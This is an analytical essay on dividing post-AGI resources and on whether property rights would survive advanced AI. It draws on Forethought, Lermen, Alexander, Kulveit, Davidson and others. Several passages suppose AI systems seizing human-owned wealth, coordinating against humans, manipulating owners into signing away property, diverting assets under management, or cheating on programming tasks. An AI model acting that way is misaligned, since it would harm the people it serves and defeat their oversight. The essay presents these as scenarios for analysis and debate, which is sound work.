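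*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even the actor most likely to win a race may have a good reason to share while the result is still in doubt. In its example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources and expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

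Forethought assumes that both powers are averse to risk and value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A power with probability *p* of winning is then indifferent between the race and a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. At even odds that is only 100 units, although the race would yield about 5,000 on average. The table applies the same formula to a leader who could have a guaranteed 60%, or 6,000 units.

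| Leader's chance of winning | Guaranteed units worth as much as the race, to the leader | The same, to its rival | Would the leader accept 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | No |

The leader accepts 60% as long as its chance of winning is below about 94%, and the rival gladly accepts the other 40%. Both would accept an even split if their chances of winning were anywhere between about 8% and 92%.

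These results depend heavily on how much the leader dislikes risk. If value rises with the square root of resources, the leader accepts a 60% share only if its chance of winning a race is no more than about 77%. A leader that values every unit equally refuses that share if its chance is above 60%, unless a race would destroy part of the prize. With an 80% chance of winning, it would accept only if it expected the race to destroy at least a quarter of the prize. This weakens the argument, because an actor that wants to fill the universe with something is likely to value the last galaxy as much as the first. Governments that mainly want to be safe and rich are more likely to accept a division.

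Better protection for losers makes the deal slightly harder to reach. If the loser were guaranteed 100 units instead of 1, the leader would refuse a 60% share when its chance of winning was above about 89%.

The case for acting early rests on the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets the least it would accept. At even odds, the surplus is 9,800 units. If everyone will learn next year that one power has a 90% chance of winning, but no one yet knows which, the surplus will then be 6,016 units, whoever the favourite is. At 99%, it would be 879. Forethought shows that, under its assumptions, the expected surplus falls over time from any starting odds, and that the weaker side can offer the stronger one enough to make it better off agreeing now than waiting.

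The odds may already be shifting toward the US. In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. That share would make Washington less willing to accept an even split, though it wouldn't amount to a 99% chance of owning the solar system, since rivals could jam, hack or attack launch sites. Even an attractive deal may not last. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the same work, objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker.

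### What the agreement would have to say

Even a leader willing to accept 60% of the resources would need to know which resources were being divided and why its share was 60%. Suppose an expansionist actor has 90% of present wealth and 10% of the people, and a patient actor has the rest. The patient actor gets 990 units of a 9,900-unit frontier if shares follow wealth, and 8,910 if they follow population. Shares could also follow each side's chance of winning a race for the frontier, which would reward whoever had prepared for one.

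Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) raises further questions without firmly answering them: whether future generations and digital people should have shares, what happens to the shares of people who don't care about distant stars, and how much should remain in common ownership or as nature reserve. Dividing resources by headcount would be especially risky with digital people, because an actor could increase its share by running more copies. The parties could prevent this by counting everyone on a fixed date, but anyone who came into existence later would then depend on the generosity of those already counted.

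Actors could reserve part of the frontier for latecomers. If the two in the earlier example left 20% unassigned, each would own 3,960 units instead of 4,950. They would still need a rule for drawing on the reserve, or the fastest-growing population would soon take most of it.

Nobody knows yet which resources will matter, so a treaty that divides only named places could miss nearly everything of value. The same essay points out that the Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A treaty that divided the sunlight falling on the Earth would leave almost all solar energy to whoever built the first collectors. Dividing space into regions has a similar problem. If two regions look equal but one turns out to be ten times richer, whoever holds the poorer one has about 9% of the total instead of half. Giving each owner a fixed percentage of whatever anyone finds would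 avoid this, but the owners would have to keep measuring each other's discoveries. A community that wants to be left alone might prefer a region with a clear boundary.

They would also need to decide whether owners can sell. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. According to Forethought, most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums during hyperinflation, and a few insiders acquired much of the wealth. A patient actor may be less hasty, but it could easily misjudge what a galaxy is worth. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than perhaps 10% of their eventual claim, and that a future AI chosen by agreement could void deals that were clearly misconceived when people made them.

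### Interim agreements and their expiry

Governments may find a temporary agreement easier to sign. Forethought's 2025 essay favours expiry dates when people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the use of space resources. Its model is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. The members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The essay credits the temporary terms with helping to bring in countries other than the US. Forethought's later paper similarly proposes dividing only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years.

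However, an expiry date can be dangerous for a patient actor. If two actors start with equal wealth and grow at 2% and 5% a year, the slower one has 36% of their combined wealth after 20 years. If they then renegotiated the division in proportion to wealth, its share of the frontier would fall from half to 36%. Forethought acknowledges this problem and adds that both sides might race for a strong bargaining position as the date approached.

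If the frontier goes back to first come, first served when talks fail, the stronger side can get what it wants by refusing to sign. If the old shares stay in force until everyone agrees to change them, the weaker side is safer, but any mistake in the original division is very hard to correct. The parties might do best to fix the percentages permanently and review everything else.

Some steps would be useful long before anyone could negotiate percentage shares. Forethought expects the default to be "seizers keepers", under which a country or company keeps whatever it grabs first, and fears that this could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority. It suggests limits on grabbing resources that take effect only once an explosion in AI capabilities has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Governments that think neither will ever happen would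 lose nothing by agreeing. It also suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Will MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that someone should work out a good way to allocate space in advance, in case its present treatment as a commons breaks down.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* favors dividing resources in advance over simply delaying expansion, because countries may be unable to agree on a serious delay. Division also requires agreement, and on more details, so it isn't clearly easier to achieve. But it could remove most of the reason to race, whereas a delay only postpones the race.

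### Whether protected owners would think well

Wei Dai raises a different objection, that people might waste the time. He argues that today's habits of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and spread because other societies were conquered or copied them to keep up. Without that pressure, standards of argument could drift like fashions in clothing, since people choose beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. He expects bad deliberation to destroy well over half of the future's potential value.

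Christiano shares some of this worry. In his examples, Alice never thinks about how to use her resources, and Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions. Competition would normally shrink their influence, but secure property lets them keep it. Still, he sees little evidence that societies decline permanently, and he notes that violence and insecure property seem to play an essential part in many declines that do occur. He guesses that people will lose about 10% of potential value through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second.

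Wei Dai conceded that nobody can have direct evidence about permanent decline, but he pointed to a decline he could already see. For example, a friend he had trusted with much of his money feared for Wei Dai's life because Wei Dai planned to get a COVID vaccine. Wei Dai asked what mechanism would bring such people back to their senses, and Christiano's guesses do not include one.

Even on Christiano's figures, the quality of the thinking matters far more than its speed. Halving the easy failures would save 5% of all potential value, as much as 50 million years of delay would lose at a billionth a year. He would therefore like to keep some safe kinds of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live. He worries more that people will use AI to lock in a bad view before they have finished thinking, and he leans towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make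 possible. Dividing resources in advance is also a binding commitment, but it could settle only who owns what and leave people free to change their minds about how to use it.

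## The case that ownership fails when owners lose power

A property agreement protects a weaker party only while the stronger party prefers to keep the agreement or someone can force it to comply. Critics of the case for property expect neither condition to last once owners have lost their economic and military power. A treaty that gave a patient actor 40% of the frontier would then no longer protect that share. Someone might seize everything at once, or the owner might lose it over decades through lawful taxes, contracts and court rulings.

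### Open seizure

By January 2026 some writers on AI were discussing whether shares in AI companies would buy whole galaxies. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, replied in an essay that month that these writers lacked imagination. He described property rights as entries in government databases that matter only because an owner, a state or some other organisation backs them with force. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be stronger than all of these backers.

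Lermen asked his readers to consider the choice from the AI's side. It could keep the universe and do what it liked with it, or it could hand the universe to humans, do whatever they asked, and perhaps let them replace it with another AI. The humans' legal ownership of shares gives it no reason to choose the second. The same goes for a human who controls such an AI. Lermen doubted that the head of an AI company who had made the AI loyal to himself would step down because the board pointed out its legal right to dismiss him. Many patient actors would face this kind of rival, a person or government with obedient AIs.

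Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, was just as dismissive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a response to an essay on inequality by Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, quotes him as saying that relying on humans' legal title to property is like writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Assadi would reply that strong owners need property law to protect them from one another. Lermen accepted that many AIs might respect each other's property, since countries often lose less by following international law than by going to war, but he saw no reason for them to extend this to humans. Mowshowitz expects that if humans still held a lot of wealth, AIs would at some point coordinate to take it while leaving their own property rights intact. Neither shows that AIs could exclude humans without starting to worry that some of them would be excluded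 next. Their argument is much stronger when there is a single dominant AI, or a ruler who controls one, and Assadi agrees with them in that case.

A commenter on Lermen's essay thought that property might rest on something more basic than a database, because animals defend territories too. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled animals that compete for a prize by either fighting or backing down. Those that let whoever arrived first keep the prize outcompete those that always fight and those that always give way. But this works only if an animal that attacks an owner can expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose losing a fight does ten times as much harm as winning the prize does good. An attacker with an even chance of winning can expect to lose 4.5 times the value of the prize. One that is 99% sure of winning can expect to gain 0.89 of it, and attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance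 of winning is above about 91%. So near equals may come to respect ownership without any courts, but this gives rivals no reason to respect an owner who can't fight back.

Weak owners can usually do some damage, though. Assadi told Filan that insurgents often inflict large losses on a conqueror even when they are defeated. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property became, the easier it would be for humans to destroy something valuable, unless the AIs were also much better at security.

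Even a benevolent AI might not protect property rights. Lermen saw no reason why an AI that cared about humanity's interests would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it became powerful. Such an AI could keep a patient owner comfortable and still give most of the owner's land to other people.

### Whoever writes the specification

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in the comments that the survival of property was one possibility among many. He agreed that nobody would own anything if AI had hostile goals. But AI companies train their models to follow a specification, a document describing how the model should behave. Alexander guessed that specifications would still require AIs to serve users well, obey national law and defer to something like a corporate board. Those are instructions for a good remote worker, and he didn't expect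 anyone to have much time to replace them before superintelligence arrived. AI that followed them could preserve today's law and money, with the support of company leaders and politicians who are rich under the present system.

Alexander thought a chief executive would find it hard to rewrite the specification for his own benefit. The executive's staff, shareholders and government would object if he did it openly, and to do it secretly he would need help from the people who train and test the models. Alexander compared the executive to the head of a hospital who wants the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

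Lermen answered that companies had written these documents for chatbots, and that a model that learns to follow one in familiar situations may still not follow it when it has a chance to take over. A commenter who also disagreed with Alexander said that models still cheated on programming tasks. Another suggested that a chief executive could, in steps that would each look harmless, define the specification as whatever document carried the company's digital signature, keep a copy of the signing key, and swap the document at the last moment. Someone else asked what would stop a whole company from using its AI against the rest of the world, which would require no plot inside the company.

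Alexander's reply leaves a problem for owners even if the AI obeys perfectly, because ordinary shareholders won't write its specification. They have no direct way to influence an AI's goals while the technology is advancing quickly, so directors, executives or officials would decide which property survived. One commenter imagined a board dividing control of the AI by shareholding, because this was closest to its legal duty and an obvious way to split things. Another thought that people who had just taken over the world would more naturally give themselves equal shares, since a division by shareholding might mostly benefit outsiders.

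Alexander pointed out that wealth still exists in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where a small committee controls the AIs. But even the richest tycoon there ranks below the committee's members. His argument gives some reason to expect that money will survive, but less to expect that any particular owner will keep it against the committee's wishes.

### Owners who can't supervise their managers

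An owner can also keep legal title to what it owns but lose control of it. In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a peaceful transition in which humans begin with all the capital and live off the returns. He compared these humans to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, so they seemed perfectly placed to profit from new industries that needed enormous investments in factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures or lost their importance altogether.

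Besides dilution and access to new investments, Millidge argues that owning a business gives people surprisingly little control over it. Managers know how the company works and think about it all day, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Shareholders can often do little more than stop the worst abuses. AI managers would be even harder to supervise, because they would think faster, coordinate better and work in industries that no human investor understood. Millidge therefore thinks humans could lose effective control well before they lost their majority of the shares.

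Even modest leakage can cancel the benefit of owning fast-growing assets. Suppose an owner's assets earn 5% a year and its managers divert 3% of them each year into fees and projects of their own. The owner's holding then grows at just under 2%. The owner has taken the risks of investing in fast growth but does slightly worse than the patient actor who grew at 2% in the earlier example.

Knowledge also affects who gains from a contract. Millidge argues that feudal landowners knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge nearly all of the surplus as rent, but knew much less about factories. If a piece of land produces a surplus of 100 a year as a farm and 1,000 as a factory site, a landowner who understands only farming may gladly rent it out for 150 a year. The industrialist keeps the other 850 without cheating the landowner.

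Readers disagreed about whether European aristocrats kept their wealth when they lost power. One noted that the heirs of nobles are still very rich on average, and concluded that many families kept their holdings. Others replied that this overlooks the families who lost everything in revolutions and land reforms. Eighteenth-century Europe had 3 or 4 million nobles, about 2% of its population, and today's titled British families are a tiny remnant of that class.

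A more serious objection is that trustworthy AI would solve the supervision problem. One commenter argued that aristocrats with a given share of the capital would have been fine if the same share of industrialists and workers had been fully devoted to enriching them. Such AI could protect a patient actor that needs time to choose its goals but is willing to let an AI manage its money. An actor that refuses to delegate would still be in the landowner's position, trying to judge offers from people who know far more than it does.

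### States that no longer need their citizens

Owners who can't defend their property themselves depend on a state to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work in government offices and fight wars. A population with serious complaints can therefore do a lot of harm by refusing. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the administration and the fighting, governments could ignore those complaints, even if they had no hostility toward their citizens.

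Countries that live off oil are a partial precedent. In Equatorial Guinea, little of the oil money reaches ordinary people, but Norway spends its oil money on generous public services, so it is hard to argue that neglect is inevitable. However, Norway had a working democracy before it found oil, when the government still needed its taxpayers, so its example is most encouraging for people who build good institutions early.

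Kulveit has made a similar argument against Patel's hopes for property. *Dos Capital* reports that he expects the human share of capital to go to zero and the human share of useful military force to follow. People would then have no threats left to make and would lose control of the state. Patel had found it encouraging that institutions designed in the 1780s can still govern a company as large as Apple. A reply under his essay pointed out that labour's share of national income has hardly changed in more than a century. The American government has therefore needed its people throughout Apple's history, so the Apple example is weak evidence about a time when the government no longer needs them.

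Tom Davidson of Forethought is less worried. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that all income will go to human owners of capital if AIs earn no wages, and that humans can tax AI wages at more than 50% if they do. Trustworthy AI could also invest for its owners and warn political leaders before they lost control. He thinks that every human losing power, despite AI doing what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by AI with bad goals.

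But Davidson grants that states may stop serving most of their citizens, and that power could end up with a few officials, executives and capital owners. For a patient actor outside that group, this outcome is close to the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Kulveit replied that even people who keep formal power may lose real power. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, and he had a large say in what they charged. The present king has almost no say in how much tax is charged or how it is spent. Similarly, a government could tax AI in the name of humans who have no influence over how the money is spent.

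One commenter objected that kings did not lose power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, the French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, and later British kings had good reason to give way without a fight. This history makes the tax authority a poor example of a gradual, peaceful loss, but it supports the more general claim that formal rights become weak when someone else controls the army.

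David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that civilisation could head towards outcomes nobody wants even if AIs were faithful to particular people or groups. He expected something like growth for its own sake. Davidson doubts that the few people in charge of the leading states and companies would compete that hard when they could foresee the result. He also expects a gradual problem to leave people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If citizens used their remaining influence to interrupt that progress, the later stages might never arrive, but they would have to act while governments still needed them.

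### Taking property by lawful means

Owners could lose their wealth without anyone voiding their titles. A government that had nothing to fear from them could tax them, change the statutes or appoint friendly judges, and private rivals could use contracts and persuasion.

Taxes are the most familiar method, and people who expect property to survive sometimes recommend them. Patel and Trammell proposed heavy taxes on inheritance and wealth to limit inequality. In his response to their essay, Mowshowitz noted that heavy wealth taxes are a well-meant way of not respecting private property.

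Even a tax that treats everyone alike can shrink a slow owner's property. Suppose the two actors who start with 50 units each and grow at 2% and 5% a year both pay a wealth tax of 3% a year. If neither gets any of the money back, after a century the patient actor will have about 17 units, a loss of two-thirds, and the expansionist will have about 313. This could happen even if humans and robots lived under the same law, as Hanson wanted.

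A land tax could force out a community that wants to stay where it is. Suppose land sells for 20 times its yearly rent and the yearly tax is 1% of its price. A farm that would rent for 20,000 is worth 400,000, and its owners owe 4,000 in tax. If data centre operators would pay 400,000 a year for the same fields, the price rises to 8 million and the tax to 80,000, four times the old rent. The owners could rent out the land and become rich, but they probably couldn't go on farming it. One participant in the debate over property suggested that AIs indifferent to humans might vote for taxes on land and materials so high that people died out.

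Legislators could also change what counts as ownership. English and American law already let squatters acquire neglected land in some circumstances after enough years. A statute cancelling any claim its owner had not used for 20 years might seem a sensible way to prevent waste, but it would mainly hurt owners who had decided to wait.

Lermen thinks an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything they own, because they would be too far behind it to bargain as equals. A comparably capable AI adviser could read contracts for them. A patient actor that didn't trust such an adviser could refuse every complicated offer, but it would also miss many good deals.

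If AIs produced most of what people read and watched, they might persuade owners to give up control voluntarily, without needing a contract. Kulveit argues that money is a weak defence against ideas. He believes anonymous social media accounts can influence Elon Musk's thinking, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that human owners would still choose and pay for what they consumed, and that others would see people AI had exploited doing badly and copy those who were flourishing. But that could take a generation, and owners who had given away their property couldn't easily get it back, even if they learned from the mistake.

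Courts are supposed to protect owners from some of these abuses. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. If judges did the same, whoever controlled the AI could decide property disputes without changing any statutes. Davidson thinks this reliance would be fine if the AI were trustworthy, and suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests.

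Lawful methods also weaken the fear of being next, which is the deterrent in *The case for AI property rights*. If the other states took everything from Alaskans, everyone would recognise it as a seizure. It is much harder to tell which land tax increase or ruling on an old contract should frighten other owners. General taxes have some limit because the strong pay them too. Patient owners have more to fear from rules that sound general but fall mostly on them, such as a tax on idle land.

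### Pensioners, small investors and the vote

Defenders of property answer that powerless people own things today. Patel gives the example of pensioners. Workers could surely overpower them, yet pensioners mostly keep what they have. Similarly, someone with ten shares in a company can't outvote its founder, and large shareholders could hire better lawyers, yet small shareholders still receive their dividends and mostly keep their shares.

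These owners have little power individually, but they vote. Pensioners are numerous and turn out reliably, and governments that let company insiders rob small shareholders would lose the support of many households. This protection depends on owners keeping the vote, on there being enough of them to matter, and on officials and soldiers obeying the result.

Voting might not protect patient owners. If 8 trillion AIs could vote, 8 billion people would have only 0.1% of the votes. If only humans could vote, most of them might still side with the expansionists against a patient minority. Mowshowitz also doubts that the electorate will remain a main source of power once it provides neither wealth nor military strength. People without capital would then live on charity. He thinks a very small tax could pay for it in such a rich economy. That might keep them comfortable, but it wouldn't restore any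 property they had lost.

Foreign investors are a better example for the defenders, because they usually can't vote in the countries where they invest. Governments often protect them anyway, to attract more money later. A patient actor could count on the same treatment as long as others still wanted its capital.

Assadi also suggested to Filan that AIs might want to work for a while and then enjoy their wealth, which would give them their own reason to protect pensioners. He called the idea speculative and didn't want to rest his argument on it. Filan pointed out that anyone who built an AI to do work would prefer one with no wish to retire.

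Pensioners are also more exposed than workers when protection fails. Davidson asked Kulveit why the state would matter more in an AI economy when property already depends on it completely. Another participant replied that workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. If AI did all the work, every human owner would be in the pensioners' position, and a single hostile law could leave them with no way to recover.

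## The case that lawful growth can displace patient owners

A patient actor's share can shrink even if hostile taxes and biased judges take nothing from it. In the earlier example of growth at 2% and 5%, the share shrank only because the actor chose to grow slowly. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a smaller economy could fall behind even if it followed the same growth rule as its larger rival and used AI just as freely.

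He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his answers tentative and deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader. He writes mainly about countries, but the argument could apply to any producer that reinvests its proceeds.

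### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries both grow at this rate, their relative sizes stay the same. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times the size a century later, because being bigger doesn't make a country grow faster.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. One explanation is that, for most of history, more output supported more people, who produced still more and came up with more ideas. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. AI and robots could start it again, because an economy can use its output to build more of them. If twice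 as many workers and machines would by themselves produce twice as much, and the extra workers also improve technology, output more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

He illustrates this kind of growth with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t). Y(t) is an economy's output at time *t*, Y₀ is its starting output, and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 1/6,000 and two economies that neither trade nor copy each other's technology start with outputs of 60 and 40.

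| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Smaller economy's output | Smaller economy's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.0% | 40 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 2.0% | 60 | 1.0% | 67% |
| 80 | 300 | 5.0% | 86 | 1.4% | 78% |
| 90 | 600 | 10.0% | 100 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100.0% | 118 | 2.0% | 98% |

The smaller economy almost triples its output, but its share falls from 40% to 2%. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 100, so the equation must become inaccurate before then. Davidson's argument depends only on a period in which output doubles every couple of years. A leader that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead when both economies grow at today's 3%. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

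This makes pausing to think much more damaging. In the table, the smaller economy reaches 60 in year 50, so it follows the leader's path 50 years late. Suppose instead that both had started at 60, but one stopped growing for ten years to deliberate and then followed the same equation. In year 99 it would have 545 and its rival 6,000, giving it 8% of the total. With steady growth rates, ten slow years reduced the patient actor's share only from 50% to 43%.

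### Why the leader would need half of world output

The most obvious objection is that countries trade. If they trade extensively, their combined economy determines how fast they grow, so the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The US produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow without trade, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it.

Davidson concludes that a country would first need more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI also increased American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25% to about 72%. The same increase would take China's share from about 20% to two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, because an eightfold gain is much easier from 1% than from 25%, and its rise took four centuries and involved an empire. By Davidson's figures,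 a bloc of the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce just over half of world output. A patient country inside such a bloc might keep pace with its partners, as long as they didn't exclude it.

Davidson is not convinced that dependence on trade would stop a leading country from outgrowing the rest of the world. No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced computer chips, for example, depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and on many other specialised suppliers around the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. If its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use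 the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that preserved its lead.

His answer assumes that all countries lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the other countries' combined output fell from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. Countries that control essential supplies may also have disproportionate power for their size, at least until the leader learns to replace those supplies.

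### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson takes copying more seriously. A leader has to discover new technology, while others can imitate it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the US in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which showed that the model did better with more computing power, helped others reproduce it.

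A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Suppose an American AI company sells its services to a German manufacturer. Both gain, but other German firms also learn from the work, which reduces America's future share of world output. The company has no reason to care about that. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US, so Davidson expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. If several AI companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

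Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks many Americans would dislike making everyone poorer to exclude friendly democracies. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might do it anyway. He thinks it more likely that the US and its allies would extend their existing restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is less certain about all this than about any other part of the argument.

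One commenter thought Davidson had overestimated how well laggards could copy the leader. If AI made the leader's economy advance 100 times faster than normal, German engineers taking apart an American robot would still work at human speed, and the robot would be obsolete before they understood it. A six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead today. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, and that it should speed up designing something from clues at least as much as designing it from scratch. The two agreed that much depends on whether laggards have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson accepted that Germany might not be able to keep up during a very rapid burst of AI progress, but thought it could recover if the burst ended while industry still had years of growth ahead.

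This is a serious problem for a patient actor. Even if its AI were as good as its rivals', it would copy new technology only as fast as its people could approve each change.

### The fear of being left behind next

Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on until only two people mattered. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Assadi makes a similar argument about robbing weak owners, but a trading bloc can outgrow the others without taking anything from them.

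Davidson finds the objection interesting but doubts that it would stop a determined bloc. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make a binding promise never to split again. He is more persuaded by two other answers. Countries that exclude others on the basis of a shared ideology, such as democracy, may not expect another ideology to divide them. And a single country needn't worry that 51% of its own economy will break away, because its government could prevent that.

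A commenter questioned whether governments would keep that power once most of their citizens owned almost nothing. A patient minority has another reason for doubt, because the group that wants a breakaway might control the government that could stop it.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build more machinery and other productive capital than the rest of the world, which he estimates has about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would need nine doublings to reach $512 trillion. If it had nine months of its monopoly left, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after the arrival of AGI. He later decided to count from the point when AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, which would give the company better technology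 and make success more plausible. He still thought the company would probably fail, because a supplier like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and sell to the runner-up.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Davidson's other argument concerns the frontier, especially solar energy in space. A technological lead could make one country 90% of the world economy, but he expects technology to reach its limits eventually. Other countries would then catch up, and their shares would recover. But if the leader had taken over most of the solar system by then, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

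For example, suppose Earth has 100 units of resources and the leader owns 25. If its technology is 27 times as productive as everyone else's, it produces 90% of world output. Once the others have copied the technology, the leader's share of output falls back to 25%. Now suppose there is also a frontier of 9,900 units, and each country claims a share of it equal to its share of output at the time. If the leader claims its share while it produces 90% of output, it gets 8,910 units. After the technology has spread, the leader still owns 89% of all resources.

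In this case the leader claims only its proportional share of the frontier, so the argument doesn't require the race for space to be winner-takes-all. Davidson leaves open whether it is. If it is, a country with 60% of world output might get more than 90% of the solar system, and the race would create dominance as well as preserve it. Rivals who foresaw this would have strong reasons to interfere, though the leader might calm them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth. That promise would protect the rivals' existing property, and the leader would give up nothing in space.

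In the Forethought podcast on American launch capacity, Parrack and Davidson discussed some ordinary advantages of reaching space first: access to scarce orbital slots, more attempts at improving designs, experience with robots in space, and the use of material that nobody has to launch from Earth. SpaceX already benefits in a similar way on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *SpaceX is crowding rivals off the rockets they depend on* describes how the company launches its own Starlink satellites first and uses the income from extra subscribers to pay for more launches. Its competitors have to wait, but none of this breaks any rule. The article adds that the price of a Falcon 9 launch rose from about $54 million in 2013 to $74 million, but American consumer prices have risen by a similar proportion, so the wait is better evidence of a disadvantage than the price.

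Governments could force a dominant launch company to treat its rivals fairly. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), which compares such companies with the chartered companies of the colonial era, argues that competition between countries discourages them from doing so, because each government wants its own leading company to win.

A leader could also try to keep everyone else on the ground by filling orbit with debris, a method Fin Moorhouse investigated in *Could space debris block access to outer space*. If a rocket would hit an average of seven pieces of debris on its way up, and any hit would destroy it, its owner would need about 1,000 launches for a better-than-even chance that one got through. With an average of 15 hits, the owner would need more than 2 million. But Moorhouse concluded that nobody could put up enough debris except under extreme assumptions, partly because rockets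 could carry better shields and partly because others would notice the preparations. He thought better ways of blocking launches might exist, and a commenter suggested lasers and interceptors in orbit. Using these would be an attack, so a leader who takes everything only by shooting down rivals hasn't won through lawful growth.

### A head start in collecting sunlight

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. First, one actor might gain control of Earth through powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one might gain control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If that doesn't happen either, the competition moves to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the second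 about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. An actor that controlled most of the Sun's energy could launch ships to the stars sooner than others, and could probably stop them from launching their own.

His concern about the second stage comes from how a swarm would grow. *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes building one by dismantling Mercury. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, which power machines that dig up material and throw it into space. Factories there turn half of the material into more collectors, which send energy back to Mercury for more digging. The paper assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, and that the material takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, the job takes 31 years,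 with most of the digging in the last four.

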